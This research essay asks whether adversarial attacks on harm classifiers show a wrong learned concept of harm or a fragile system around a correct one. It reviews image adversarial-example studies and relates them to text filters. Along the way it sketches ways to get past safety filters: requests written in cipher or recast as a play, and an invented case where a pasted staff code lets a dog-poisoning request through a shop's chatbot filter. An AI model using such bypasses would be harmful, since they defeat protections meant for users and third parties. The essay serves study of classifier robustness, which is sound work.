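# Do Attacks on Harm Classifiers Show a Wrong Concept of Harm or a Fragile System Around a Right One?

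## Two explanations of a fooled classifier, and how to tell them apart

A harm classifier is a program that has learned from labelled examples to judge whether a text, request, answer or action is harmful. It can miss the harmful material it was built to catch. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that one detector scored 99.6% on prompts like those in its training data but 29.5% on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. Nobody was trying to fool that detector, but in many other cases an attacker searches for an input that gets past the classifier. The targets include chat models, which act as harm classifiers whenever they decide whether to refuse a request.

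Such failures have two broad explanations. On the wrong-concept explanation, the program learned something that matches what people mean by harm on ordinary inputs but not on all inputs, and the attacker has found an input where the two differ. On the implementation explanation, the program represents harm about as people do, but the attack breaks a step between that representation and the output. Engineers can patch a broken step, but a program with the wrong concept will keep making new errors wherever it had few training examples.

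Let h(x) be the judgement people reach about an input x after proper consideration, c(x) the system's internal judgement, and f(x) its output, the label or refusal that a user sees. The system has failed when f(x) differs from h(x). Under the wrong-concept reading, c(x) already differs from h(x), and f(x) reflects that error. Under the implementation reading, c(x) agrees with h(x) but f(x) does not. Both definitions apply to a single attacked input, so the same system can fail in one way on one input and in the other way on another.

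Cognitive scientists similarly distinguish competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies this distinction to machine errors. A native English speaker who blurts out "swimmed" makes a performance error, because they know the verb, whereas an English speaker who cannot follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks competence in the language.

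Two further kinds of failure, comprehension failure and missing information, resemble a wrong concept of harm. In a comprehension failure, the classifier misreads what the input describes. For example, it may pass a dangerous request written in cipher because it treats the text as gibberish. It may be right to pass actual gibberish, so the natural check is to put the same request in plain words and see whether the verdict changes. With missing information, the classifier never receives what a person would need to judge the input. A question about the dose of a common medicine is innocent alone but alarming after a message about a hated relative. A filter that receives only the question will pass it, and so would most people. People can lack information too. Firestone points out that some altered images differ from the originals by less than an ordinary display can render, so a person viewing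 them never receives the change.

### How an attack finds its mark

Every possible input to a classifier can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the input. For a photograph, those numbers are the pixel values. The classifier divides this space into regions, one per label, and the surface between two regions is its decision boundary. Training shifts the boundary by adjusting the network's weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces error on the labelled examples. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains that an attacker can use the same calculation, but hold the weights fixed and adjust the pixels in the direction that increases error. A change too small for a person to see may move the picture across the boundary.

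The result is an adversarial example, an input found by search that the model gets wrong but people judge correctly. In a familiar example from Buckner (2020), a network labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after changes that no human eye can detect. The essay's worry about such cases is that the model has learned the wrong concept. Developers think they have a bird recogniser, but it may instead pick out "a squiggly alien set in imagespace" that omits obvious birds and includes obvious non-birds.

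Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and the images that resemble the training data lie in a small region called the training manifold. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested whether adversarial examples lie in this region. On a synthetic set of letters, the nearest realistic image to an ordinary adversarial example was nearly always the original, which means the example had left the manifold almost at right angles. When they searched only within the manifold, errors were harder to find but still existed. They treat these as generalization errors, or ordinary mistakes on the kind of input the classifier is meant to sort. Such errors are harder to excuse than errors off the manifold, where the classifier had no nearby training examples.

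The usual defence is adversarial training. Developers search for inputs that the current model gets wrong, train it on them with the correct labels, and repeat. Mathematically, an inner search finds the allowed change to each input that most increases the model's error, and an outer search finds weights that keep that error low.

### A perfect score with the wrong boundary

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built a task simple enough to work out exactly how far a test score can mislead. The inputs are points in 500 dimensions, with one class on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3 around the same centre. The correct rule classifies each point by its distance from the centre.

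One of their networks has a boundary that they could write down. After a rotation of the axes, it computes

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²

where the z's are the coordinates of the point and the α's are learned weights. A total below 1 means "inner sphere" and a total above 1 means "outer". The boundary is therefore an ellipsoid, and it separates the spheres perfectly only if every α lies between 1/1.3², about 0.59, and 1.

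After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere. Yet 325 of its 500 weights lay outside the permitted range (a figure caption in the same paper gives 394).

A random point's length is spread over all 500 axes, so the errors cancel and the total comes out close to the average weight times the squared radius. An average near 0.8 gives about 0.8 for the inner sphere and 1.35 for the outer, both on the correct side of 1, even if most individual weights are wrong. Gilmer and colleagues put the chance that a random point exposes a mistake at roughly 1 in 10²⁰. But an attacker can choose the point. If one weight is 1.2, the point at distance 1 along that axis and at zero on all the others lies on the inner sphere, but its total is 1.2, so the network classifies it as outer.

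That misclassified point is on the manifold, a legitimate member of its class. Such errors also lie close to typical points. In a more conventional network, which had trained on 50 million points and also made no errors on 20 million test points, the nearest error was on average 0.18 away from a random point on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. For this dataset, any model that misclassifies a small fixed fraction of the sphere provably has errors near most of its points. On handwritten digits, an ordinary network's errors lay much closer to typical images than its error rate required, so geometry alone cannot fully explain the errors on real images.

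By the definitions above, the ellipsoid is a wrong concept. The network's internal judgement is the weighted sum, its output accurately reflects that sum, and the sum is not the radius. Gilmer and colleagues write of a model "misunderstanding" the task while generalizing impressively. The ellipsoid could also be called an inaccurate sphere, with some justification, because the task did not force the mistake. The same network learned a perfect boundary from 50 million training points, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that yields a near-perfect, attack-resistant classifier from a modest amount of data. But ordinary training does not reliably prevent the mistake. When the researchers started the network at a perfect boundary and continued training, the average loss fell and adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps, because training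 rewards being right on average. A developer who looked only at test scores could not have distinguished the perfect network from the flawed one.

Here is an invented case of the opposite kind. A hardware shop puts a filter in front of its chat assistant. One part of the filter gives each message a harm score between 0 and 1. Another part subtracts 0.6 if the message contains a staff code, then blocks anything still above 0.5. The shop added the subtraction because the filter kept blocking employees who asked about solvents. A customer asks how to poison a neighbour's dog, and the message scores 0.97 and is blocked. The customer then finds the staff code on a receipt and pastes it in. The harm score is still 0.97, but the subtraction leaves 0.37, so the message goes through. People judge the request harmful and the harm score is correctly high, so only the output is wrong. Unlike the ellipsoid,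 this filter can be repaired without changing how it scores harm, by deleting the subtraction.

Real networks can rarely be divided this neatly, but one proposed mechanism is similar. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, which is known as superposition, but changing one feature then affects others. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that in toy models, changing the overlap changed robustness and changing robustness changed the overlap. In ResNet18, an image network, they tested only the second direction and found that adversarial training did change the overlap. If they are right, a network might hold the right features and fail because they overlap. This fits the implementation reading unless the interference reaches the feature that carries the harm judgement itself, in which case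 c is wrong too.

### Is there a concept behind the outputs?

A sceptic may object that a classifier is just a function from inputs to outputs. On this view, its concept of harm is the set of inputs it labels harmful, and there is no separate concept for the rest of the system to misapply.

The same difficulty appears in the philosophical debate about rule-following that Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein started. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes Smith, who systematically forgets to carry and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. It seems obvious that Smith means addition and makes a mistake. But if the answers she is disposed to give determine what she means by "+", then she means a different function, addition without carrying, and 28 is correct. One proposed solution is to count only the answers she gives in normal conditions, with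 nothing interfering. Critics reply that nobody can say which conditions are normal without already knowing which function she means. A developer who sets attacked inputs aside as abnormal has the same problem.

In practice, the distinction becomes meaningful again when there is a second way to read the judgement. If Smith checks her sum with two piles of pebbles and withdraws the 28, that is some evidence that she made a slip. If she stands by it, the case that she is using a different function gets stronger. An engineer needs only two readings that could disagree, although a determined sceptic can reinterpret the pebbles as well.

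Researchers can take such readings from language models. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) scored candidate answers to about 1,700 factual questions using the probabilities that a model attaches to its words and, separately, a small classifier trained on its internal states. Across three models, the internal scores ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably than the probabilities did, with an average relative gap of 40% and a range from 14% to 57%. In 9% of the questions, the internal score put the right answer first even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The questions were about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, so the results are not evidence about harm, but they do show that researchers can measure a gap between c and f.

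Without a second reading, I think the sceptic is right. In the ellipsoid, c and f are the same sum, and every error is by default an error in the concept.

### Five tests

One test is whether the model still internally judges a request as harmful after the attack. Researchers check this with a probe, a small classifier trained on a larger model's internal activations. If the probe still marks the request as harmful while the model complies, that supports the implementation reading. This could happen, since *HARC* (2026) finds separable internal signals for harm and refusal. But a probe is itself a learned classifier and can also be fooled. The detector that fell from 99.6% to 29.5% was a probe. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) add in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that a feature can be decodable from a network that makes no significant use of it. A surviving signal is therefore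 stronger evidence if changing it changes what the model does.

One test is whether the failure appears without an attacker. Firestone mentions an image classifier that labelled an overturned school bus on a wintry road a snowplow, though nobody had tampered with the picture. When errors occur on natural inputs, it is harder to blame an attacker for breaking a system that otherwise works, although mislabelling an upside-down bus may also be a failure of comprehension.

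*Do separately trained models share the error?* An error caused by a quirk of one network's wiring should not appear in other networks. But Buckner reports that networks with different parameters and training sets often give an adversarial example the same wrong label. This suggests a common pattern in the data, perhaps one that truly predicts the label but that people do not notice. Buckner likens the puzzle to Nelson Goodman's "grue", a predicate that applies to things green before a certain date or blue after it. Every emerald examined before that date fits both "grue" and "green". Crowding can also produce errors that transfer between models, which weakens this evidence, because correlations in the data shape how features overlap, according to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025).

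*Do more context or capacity remove it?* Context and capacity need separate treatment. Millière and Rathkopf recount a comparison in which language models did worse than people on deeply nested sentences. The people had received instruction and practice, and when another researcher gave the models comparable preparation in the form of a few examples, the models did as well or better. Their weights had not changed, so the ability was already there. A bigger model or a longer training run may instead create a concept that the earlier system lacked, as the extra data did for the ellipsoid. In a 2018 exchange quoted in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that adversarial training would probably work given enough capacity and data, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk, expected the squiggles to persist despite any realistic increase in computing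 power.

*Does a hardened model agree with people on new inputs?* Adversarial training may teach a model to resist only the attacks used in training, and Gilmer and colleagues note that errors have been found just beyond the distances it covered. Agreement with people on unfamiliar inputs is better evidence that the model's boundary has moved towards the human one. Measuring that agreement requires human subjects, because a program can search for pictures that raise the model's error but cannot confirm that an altered bird still looks like a bird to people.

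## Image classifiers and the patterns people cannot see

Small pixel changes that flip an image's label are the best-studied way of fooling a classifier. They involve no judgement of harm, but they allow an experiment that would be hard to run on requests or stories. Researchers can train a new network on the patterns that an attack adds to pictures, then test whether those patterns help it classify unaltered pictures.

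### Computing the change

A loss function L(x, y) measures how badly a network's output for image x fits the label y. Its gradient with respect to x is a list with one entry per pixel value, giving how fast the loss would rise if that value rose slightly. To turn a dog into a plane, an attacker computes the gradient for the label "plane" and moves every pixel value a little way in the direction that lowers the loss. If the total change exceeds a fixed limit ε, the attacker pulls the picture back to the closest one within the limit, and then repeats the step:

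x_next = Π_ε( x − α ∇ₓL(x, plane) )

Here α is the step size, and Π_ε pulls the picture back within the limit ε. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) used ten such steps per picture and got a network to give the chosen wrong label more than 99% of the time.

The change can be so faint because an image contains many numbers, and small changes to each can add up. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, stores each picture as 3,072 numbers. Suppose a network's score for "plane" were a weighted sum of those numbers, with every weight of size w, and each number changed by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the changes were randomly positive or negative, they would mostly cancel and move the score by about 1.7w. If each change had the same sign as its weight, together they would move the score by about 92w. Real networks are not weighted sums, but Buckner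 reports that they can behave too much like them far from their training examples, so that small differences accumulate from layer to layer. The network in the panda example classified the altered image as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

This leaves open why the network gave weight to those pixels. Planes usually appear against a blue sky, so a blue tint is real evidence for "plane" in such a collection, and the gradient may well make the dog picture slightly bluer, as Nakkiran points out. But the same gradient may also contain a component that is unrelated to planes and only exploits an irregularity in one network's weights. Most of the research since 2019 has tried to find out how much attacks rely on each of these.

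### Useful features, robust and non-robust

The case for honest evidence comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function φ that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It might measure how furry the picture is. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they distinguish three cases:

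- A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that the average of y·φ(x) is at least some ρ > 0.
- It is robustly useful if the correlation survives an attack, so that the average is still at least some γ > 0 after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every image.
- It is a useful, non-robust feature if it is useful but an attacker can destroy or reverse the correlation.

Two features can both have an average y·φ(x) of 0.5 but differ in robustness. If the attacker can shift the first by at most 0.2, its average stays at 0.3 or above, so it is robust. If the attacker can shift the second by 2, its average can fall to −1.5, and the feature then indicates the wrong label.

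Ordinary training rewards only correlation with the label, so it does not favor a tail or a pair of ears over any other pattern that predicts the label equally well.

Even the best possible classifier can be open to attack for this reason. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a task with two bell-shaped clouds of points, centred at μ and −μ, where the ideal rule weights each coordinate by its mean divided by its variance. Suppose the first coordinate has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the second has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.05. The second is the better predictor, since its mean is two standard deviations from zero rather than one. The weights are 1 and 40, so a point at the centre of the positive class scores 1 + 4 = 5. Lowering its second coordinate by 0.15 drops the score to −1, which flips the label. The same step along the first coordinate would only lower the score to 4.85. The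 classifier has learned its data correctly, and the attack works because a step that the attacker counts as small is three standard deviations of the second coordinate.

### Training on one kind of feature at a time

People cannot list the features in a photograph and delete the fragile ones, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to separate them. For each training image, they recorded the activations in the next-to-last layer of an adversarially trained network, which feed the final decision. They then adjusted the pixels of an unrelated picture until it produced nearly the same activations, and gave it the original image's label. Because they chose the starting picture at random, its other features had no systematic link to that label. The resulting "robust dataset" contains mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. They repeated the procedure with an ordinary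 network to make a "non-robust dataset".

They trained new networks on both sets in the ordinary way and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test images. The attacks in the table limit the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If the changes are spread evenly, a limit of 0.5 allows each of the 3,072 numbers in an image to move by less than 0.01.

| How the network was trained | Accuracy on clean images | Under attack, limit 0.25 | Under attack, limit 0.5 |
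|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, non-robust dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training data raised accuracy under the weaker attack from about 4% to 48%, so the weakness does not come only from the training method. Pictures in the non-robust dataset (last row) tend to look like the random pictures they started from, so a person might see a truck labeled "frog". A network trained on these pictures still classified nearly 88% of normal photographs correctly.

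### Learning from labels that look wrong

In their best-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network, chose a target label for each training image, and altered the image slightly until the network assigned it that label. They then trained a new network from scratch on only the altered images, labeled with their targets, and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

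One version used randomly drawn targets. The new network classified 63.3% of the clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. On a nine-class selection from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, it got 87.9% right.

In the other version, they moved every label one place down the list, so that birds became "cats" and cats became "deer". Every "cat" in this training set was a picture of a bird with a faint pattern added. A network that learned the visible shape would call birds cats and do worse than guessing on normal photographs. The new networks nevertheless scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet selection.

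The new network recognises real cats, so real cat photographs must contain something like the pattern that the attack added to the bird photographs. If that pattern were a quirk of the first network, untouched cat photographs would not contain it, and learning it perfectly would not help the new network recognise them. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) makes this argument.

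Two checks strengthen the result. Ilyas and colleagues also scored the CIFAR-10 network against the shifted labels, which it would have given if it had learned from the visible shapes. It matched them only 16.2% of the time. When they made the alterations with an adversarially trained network, which supplies few fragile patterns, the new network learned the visible shapes instead, matching the shifted labels 65.5% of the time and the true ones 5.8%.

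The same idea explains why an attack made for one network can also fool another, since networks that learn from similar photographs learn similar fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the shifted-label pictures, and the designs that learned most from them were also the ones the original attacks fooled most often.

### The replies

The online journal *Distill* published a set of replies in August 2019, along with the team's answers. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the attack had added faint traces of robust features to the pictures. Goh trained a linear model on the random-target pictures using only ten provably robust features, and it reached 23.5% accuracy on clean images. Some of the 63.3% therefore probably came from robust features. The same test on the shifted-label pictures gave 6.81%, which is below chance, so robust features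 are less likely to explain the 43.7%.

A different worry is that wrong labels can carry information about the network that produced them. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network briefly, had it label its own training images, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, with the wrong labels and unaltered pixels. A new network trained only on these images reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test. Wallace also had a digit-reading network label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labeled "8". A new network trained only on these labeled clothing pictures then read 91% of handwritten digits correctly.

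Engstrom and colleagues replied that this restates their own hypothesis. A half-trained network might call a horse on grass a frog because frogs often sit on green backgrounds, and a new network that learns from this error to associate green with frogs will do better than chance on real frogs. The pattern passed between networks must still be useful on real images. The reply is fair, but the clothing experiment does show that one network can pass much of its behaviour to another through pictures unrelated to its task. That is a reason to be careful about saying that a pattern exists in the photographs independently of the kind of network that finds it.

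Nakkiran went further and built attacks with no useful pattern in them. He trained ten more networks of the same design from different random starting weights. He then searched for changes that would make the target network give the wrong label while the other ten, on average, still gave the right one. In symbols, he minimised

L(x, wrong label) + average of Lᵢ(x, true label)

where Lᵢ is the loss of the i-th extra network. The search succeeded against the target network 98.6% of the time, almost as often as the standard attack. Against a freshly trained network, the new examples worked 0.8% of the time and the standard ones 52.1%. When Nakkiran repeated the shifted-label experiment with them, the new network scored 2.5% on clean images, compared with 23.7% for standard attacks of the same size. It had learned the visible shapes and nothing else.

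His figures also qualify the claim that networks rely more on the faint patterns. With his standard attack, the new network matched the shifted labels more often than the true ones, 40.4% to 23.7%, the opposite of what Ilyas and colleagues found. He had limited how much any one pixel value could change, while they had limited the overall size of the change. When he limited the overall size, as they had, the network matched the true labels slightly more often. Which pattern a network relies on more seems to depend on the details of the attack.

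Nakkiran also made a dataset with no fragile patterns. Its pictures are all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and one label in ten is wrong. A simple rule can separate the two classes even after large changes to the pixels. A network trained on this data was robust after one pass, before its decision boundary had shifted to fit the wrong labels. Once it had trained long enough to fit 99.9% of the labels, including most of the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel value was enough to flip its answer on almost every test image.

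Engstrom and colleagues accepted all this. They had meant that many adversarial examples, though not all, come from useful features, and that fixing errors in networks will therefore not solve the problem.

### Measuring the share of bugs

If both kinds of weakness exist, we need to know how common each is. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) use the term "adversarial bugs" only for attacks that neither add nor remove a predictive feature. Their method for identifying these bugs is close to Nakkiran's. For each network under attack, they trained four more of the same design from different random starting weights, then compared the group's average output on the original picture with its output on the altered one. They divided the difference by the typical difference between clean pictures from the two classes involved. A value near 1 means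 the group responds as if the picture had really changed class, while a value near 0 means the group hardly responds, so the attack exploits a weakness specific to one set of weights.

When attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network could change each pixel value by at most one step out of 255, 64.3% of the successful ones scored below 0.10. The share fell to 39.6% at three steps, 14.5% at five, and 0.2% at eight. This suggests that attacks limited to one step rely mostly on bugs, while those allowed eight rely almost entirely on patterns that other networks have also learned. The 0.10 cutoff is a choice, and Crawford and colleagues expect a gradual transition between the two kinds. The method also depends on networks with different starting weights learning nearly the same boundary, which will not hold for every design or task.

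Two of their other results suggest that the division is more than a matter of definition. In one test, they randomly rotated, cropped and recoloured the altered pictures. Pictures altered by standard attacks kept their false label 95% of the time, but when the attacks were built not to transfer, the network returned to the right answer in 86% of cases. They also tried sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for weights that still perform well when shifted slightly. It cut the share of bugs at one step from 64.3% to 27.8%, but an attacker needed no larger a change than before to manipulate the predictive patterns.

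A bug resembles an implementation failure, as described in the last section. It is specific to one set of weights, it disappears when the picture moves slightly, and a change in training can reduce it without altering which patterns the network relies on. The resemblance doesn't prove that a bug is an implementation failure, because the four extra networks only indicate what such training usually produces, and nobody has measured the attacked network's own internal judgement. Attacks that use shared patterns are harder to explain as implementation failures.

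### What kind of pattern is it?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that useful patterns of this kind, called non-robust features, are shortcuts peculiar to a way of learning rather than real properties of cats that human eyes miss. They reason that a truly useful feature should help with more than one way of learning. To test this, they took robust and non-robust datasets made in the manner of Ilyas and colleagues and trained networks by three methods that use no labels: matching different views of one picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They then measured how accurate a simple classifier was when it used what each network had learned, as a fraction of its accuracy with natural images. On CIFAR-10, the worst result across these methods and ordinary training was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust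 ones. Attacks transferred well between different network designs that had learned from labels, but poorly between methods of learning, even when the design was the same.

The comparison may be unfair to the faint patterns. A picture in the non-robust dataset might show a truck with a faint frog pattern. A network trained to fill in hidden patches would probably focus on the truck and neglect the pattern, even if the pattern were a genuine feature of frogs. The finding that attacks rarely transfer between methods does not have this weakness, so it is better evidence.

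Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, found signs that some of the patterns are more familiar than they appear. They suspected that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. To test this, they trained networks on shifted-label pictures, so that only non-robust features could help, and tested them on pictures rebuilt to contain only robust ones. If the two kinds of feature had nothing in common, the networks should have done worse than chance. On the nine-class ImageNet selection they scored between 22% and 25%, where chance is 11%. On CIFAR-10 most scores were only a few points above chance. These results show a modest overlap between the two kinds, so some patterns may still correspond to nothing a person would name.

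Buckner also suggests that some of these patterns may be artefacts. An artefact is a regular pattern that arises when a processing system interacts with something real. A lens flare in a photograph gives good information about where the light was, but its shape comes from the lens as much as from the light, and the glowing discs were not in the scene. Buckner gives an example from his stay in Germany, where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably brought on a migraine aura, a jagged shape that drifts across the field of vision, when he rode through a certain forest. He had no visual migraines at any other time during his stay, so the aura predicted the forest perfectly even though it was not a feature of the forest.

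An artefact is neither random error nor straightforward knowledge, and people cannot distinguish it from a real property by its predictive success alone. Buckner connects this to Goodman's riddle about "grue" and "green". Quine answered the riddle by arguing that evolution shaped people to notice similarities like greenness because creatures that noticed them did well. A network has no such history, so nothing in its training favours the patterns that people find natural. This might be a disadvantage, or it might let the network detect real properties that people miss, just as some birds see real colours on other birds' feathers that people cannot.

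Nakkiran's objection to the formal definition of a non-robust feature has the same structure as Goodman's riddle. He notes that for every robust feature, there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data, so no number of ordinary photographs could distinguish the two.

Buckner suggests telling artefacts from real properties by checking whether different methods find the same pattern and whether acting on the pattern changes anything else. Li and colleagues in effect ran the first check, and found that the patterns persisted when the network design changed but mostly failed when the method of learning changed. An artefact of learning from labels would behave roughly this way, but so would a real property that is useful only when learning from labels.

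### Does the pattern belong to "cat"?

In a collection of pet photographs, a bell on the collar might predict "cat" very well, but people will still call a dog wearing a bell a dog. They will also call a dog with painted whiskers a dog, although whiskers are part of how people recognise cats. Which cues a classifier uses therefore matters less than what it does when they conflict. People drop a cue when the rest of the animal contradicts it, whereas the network follows a trace that nobody can see even when the rest of the image shows a dog.

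The non-robust dataset is evidence that the faint cues distort the network's representation of cats and dogs itself, and not only the final step that uses it. Ilyas and colleagues made each picture in that dataset by altering a random starting picture until its activations just before the final decision matched those of another picture, and the result still looked like the starting picture. In an ordinary network, a picture that looks like a truck can therefore produce nearly the same representation at that point as a picture of a frog. An earlier layer might hold a better representation, but the one in the last layer before the output is already wrong.

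For attacks that use shared patterns, the wrong-concept reading therefore fits better. The attack changes the network's internal assessment of the picture, and the output accurately reflects that change, as it did when the network had learned an ellipsoid instead of a sphere. The concept is wrong only in a mild sense, because the network was trained to use whatever predicts the label "cat", and it does. Ilyas and colleagues therefore call adversarial examples a human phenomenon. People decided which changes to a picture should not matter, and ordinary training does not convey that decision to the network.

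### From pixels to harm

Part of this should carry over to harm classifiers, which also learn from labelled examples. Training rewards them for relying on any wording that goes along with the label "harmful", whether or not a person would accept it as a reason for the label. Buckner describes an experiment by Zhou and Firestone in which people could often guess which label a network had given to a nonsense image. Zhou and Firestone proposed that networks capture what a thing looks like but cannot separate that from what it is. A harm classifier could have the same trouble with text that sounds harmful, since a murder in a detective novel sounds worse than a polite question about how many tablets would be fatal.

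Other parts do not carry over to text. Pixel values vary almost continuously, but no word lies a small fraction of the way from "dog" to "wolf". An attacker can compute a gradient for the numbers that represent a word inside a language model, but must then choose an actual word, which a reader can see. Hidden patterns are therefore a smaller part of the problem in text. A text classifier is more likely to go wrong by relying on a visible pattern that people would think irrelevant, such as a polite tone.

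A small change to a picture also leaves the correct label unchanged, so everyone agrees that the altered panda is a panda. In text, changing a single word can change the correct label. Replacing "water" with "ammonia" turns ordinary advice about mixing bleach into advice that could put someone in hospital, so a good text classifier can't ignore all small edits. Attackers also don't have to keep their edits small. They can rewrite an entire request for dangerous instructions, in another language or as a scene in a play, as long as the answer is still useful to them. Engstrom and colleagues agree that even for images, small bounded changes are a tiny part of what a classifier should withstand.

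Harm also depends on consequences, which may not be visible in the text. This makes a robust feature harder to define, because the definition requires a set of allowed changes. With pictures of cats, we can define that set by pixel distance without saying what a cat is. The set for harm would have to contain every rewording that leaves a request as harmful or as harmless as it was, and somebody must already be able to judge harm to decide which rewordings belong in it.

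## Hardened image classifiers compared with human judgement

Adversarial training can teach a network to ignore many of the faint patterns that mislead ordinary networks. In experiments, networks hardened this way respond to more of what people see than ordinary networks do, but they still disagree with people about many pictures that most people sort the same way. If hardened networks sorted pictures as people do, engineers could take resistance to attack as evidence that a classifier has the right concept.

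### What the training rewards

The inner and outer searches of adversarial training fit into one formula for the weights θ:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

where x is a training picture, y is its label, f_θ is the network and δ is any change within the limit ε. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe the usual set-up for CIFAR-10. Each of the 3,072 numbers in a picture may move by at most 8/255, about 3% of its range. The inner search takes ten gradient steps per picture, which makes training roughly nine times as expensive. The altered picture keeps its original label, so the method assumes that no change within the limit would alter what a person sees.

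Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network classifies correctly no matter which allowed change an attacker makes. Nobody can try every change, so researchers run a standard set of four attacks, called AutoAttack, and count the pictures on which all four fail. A better attack might succeed on some of these pictures, so the published figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

These figures are still well below 100%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 hardened models from the public leaderboard RobustBench with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly and 75.28% under attack, while the best ordinary model reached 99.5% on unaltered pictures. On ImageNet, where the attacker could make changes only half as large, 30 hardened models averaged 46.7% under attack.

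More computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on varying amounts of data and extrapolated that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. They predicted that matching people would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of 2024.

### Attacks that also change what people see

Part of the shortfall comes from the pictures rather than the networks. The best network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained failed on 2,629 of 10,000 attacked test pictures. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then labelled those pictures. In 727 cases the original label no longer fitted, because too few of the raters could still see the labelled object. One attacked "horse", for example, no longer looked like a horse to people. In 39% of the 727 cases, most of the human raters made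 the same mistake as the network.

This would be very surprising with an ordinary network, since attacks on ordinary networks rarely change what people see. But the other 1,902 pictures still fitted their labels, so most of the hardened network's failures were errors by human standards. The study is small, and its three human raters knew what it was about.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested how 119 people recruited online categorised altered photographs. They computed the alterations using an ordinary network and three hardened versions of the same design. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and then people chose which of nine animal categories it showed from a screen with nine buttons.

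Each picture consisted of 150,528 numbers. Ilyas and colleagues measured the distance between two pictures as the square root of the summed squared differences between their numbers. By this measure, the largest possible distance is about 388, and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. The largest changes in the main comparison had size 30, equivalent to moving every number by about 8% of its range. Random changes of that size do not affect what people see.

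Changes computed with the ordinary network had almost no effect on people either. But when the team used a network hardened against changes of size 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the team chose a target animal in advance, people picked it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a real photograph of the target animal, within the same size limit, had no such effect. The disruption was about the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

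The hardened network had therefore learned something about what makes a dog look like a dog to people, without any data on human vision beyond the labels. Its agreement with people also held for changes ten times larger than those it had trained on. The agreement was incomplete, because disrupting people took changes about twice as large as those that disrupted a similar hardened network to the same degree.

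*Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a similar effect with handwritten digits. An attack on a hardened network mostly changes meaningful strokes, for example by deleting part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4. The essay cites the animal experiment as a clue that better training may eventually remove adversarial examples, which would support Christiano's side of his disagreement with Yudkowsky.

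### Did the people make a mistake?

Gaziv and colleagues call these nearby passages between categories "wormholes" and suggest that human vision has flaws like those of the networks. Whether the people were wrong depends on what they would see with a longer look. If someone sees a frog for a fifth of a second but a dog on careful inspection, the quick answer was a performance error. If they still see a frog on careful inspection, the picture has become one of a frog, and "frog" is the right answer. The experiment did not test unlimited viewing, though Bartoldson and colleagues think extra time may not help with pictures like these.

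Pixel distance is also a poor guide to how much a picture has changed. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows an ImageNet photograph in which a change of size 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is barely noticeable. A person who then sees a pineapple does not have a faulty concept of a goldfinch. A change of size 30 may likewise be enough to add parts of a frog, if a program puts them in the right places.

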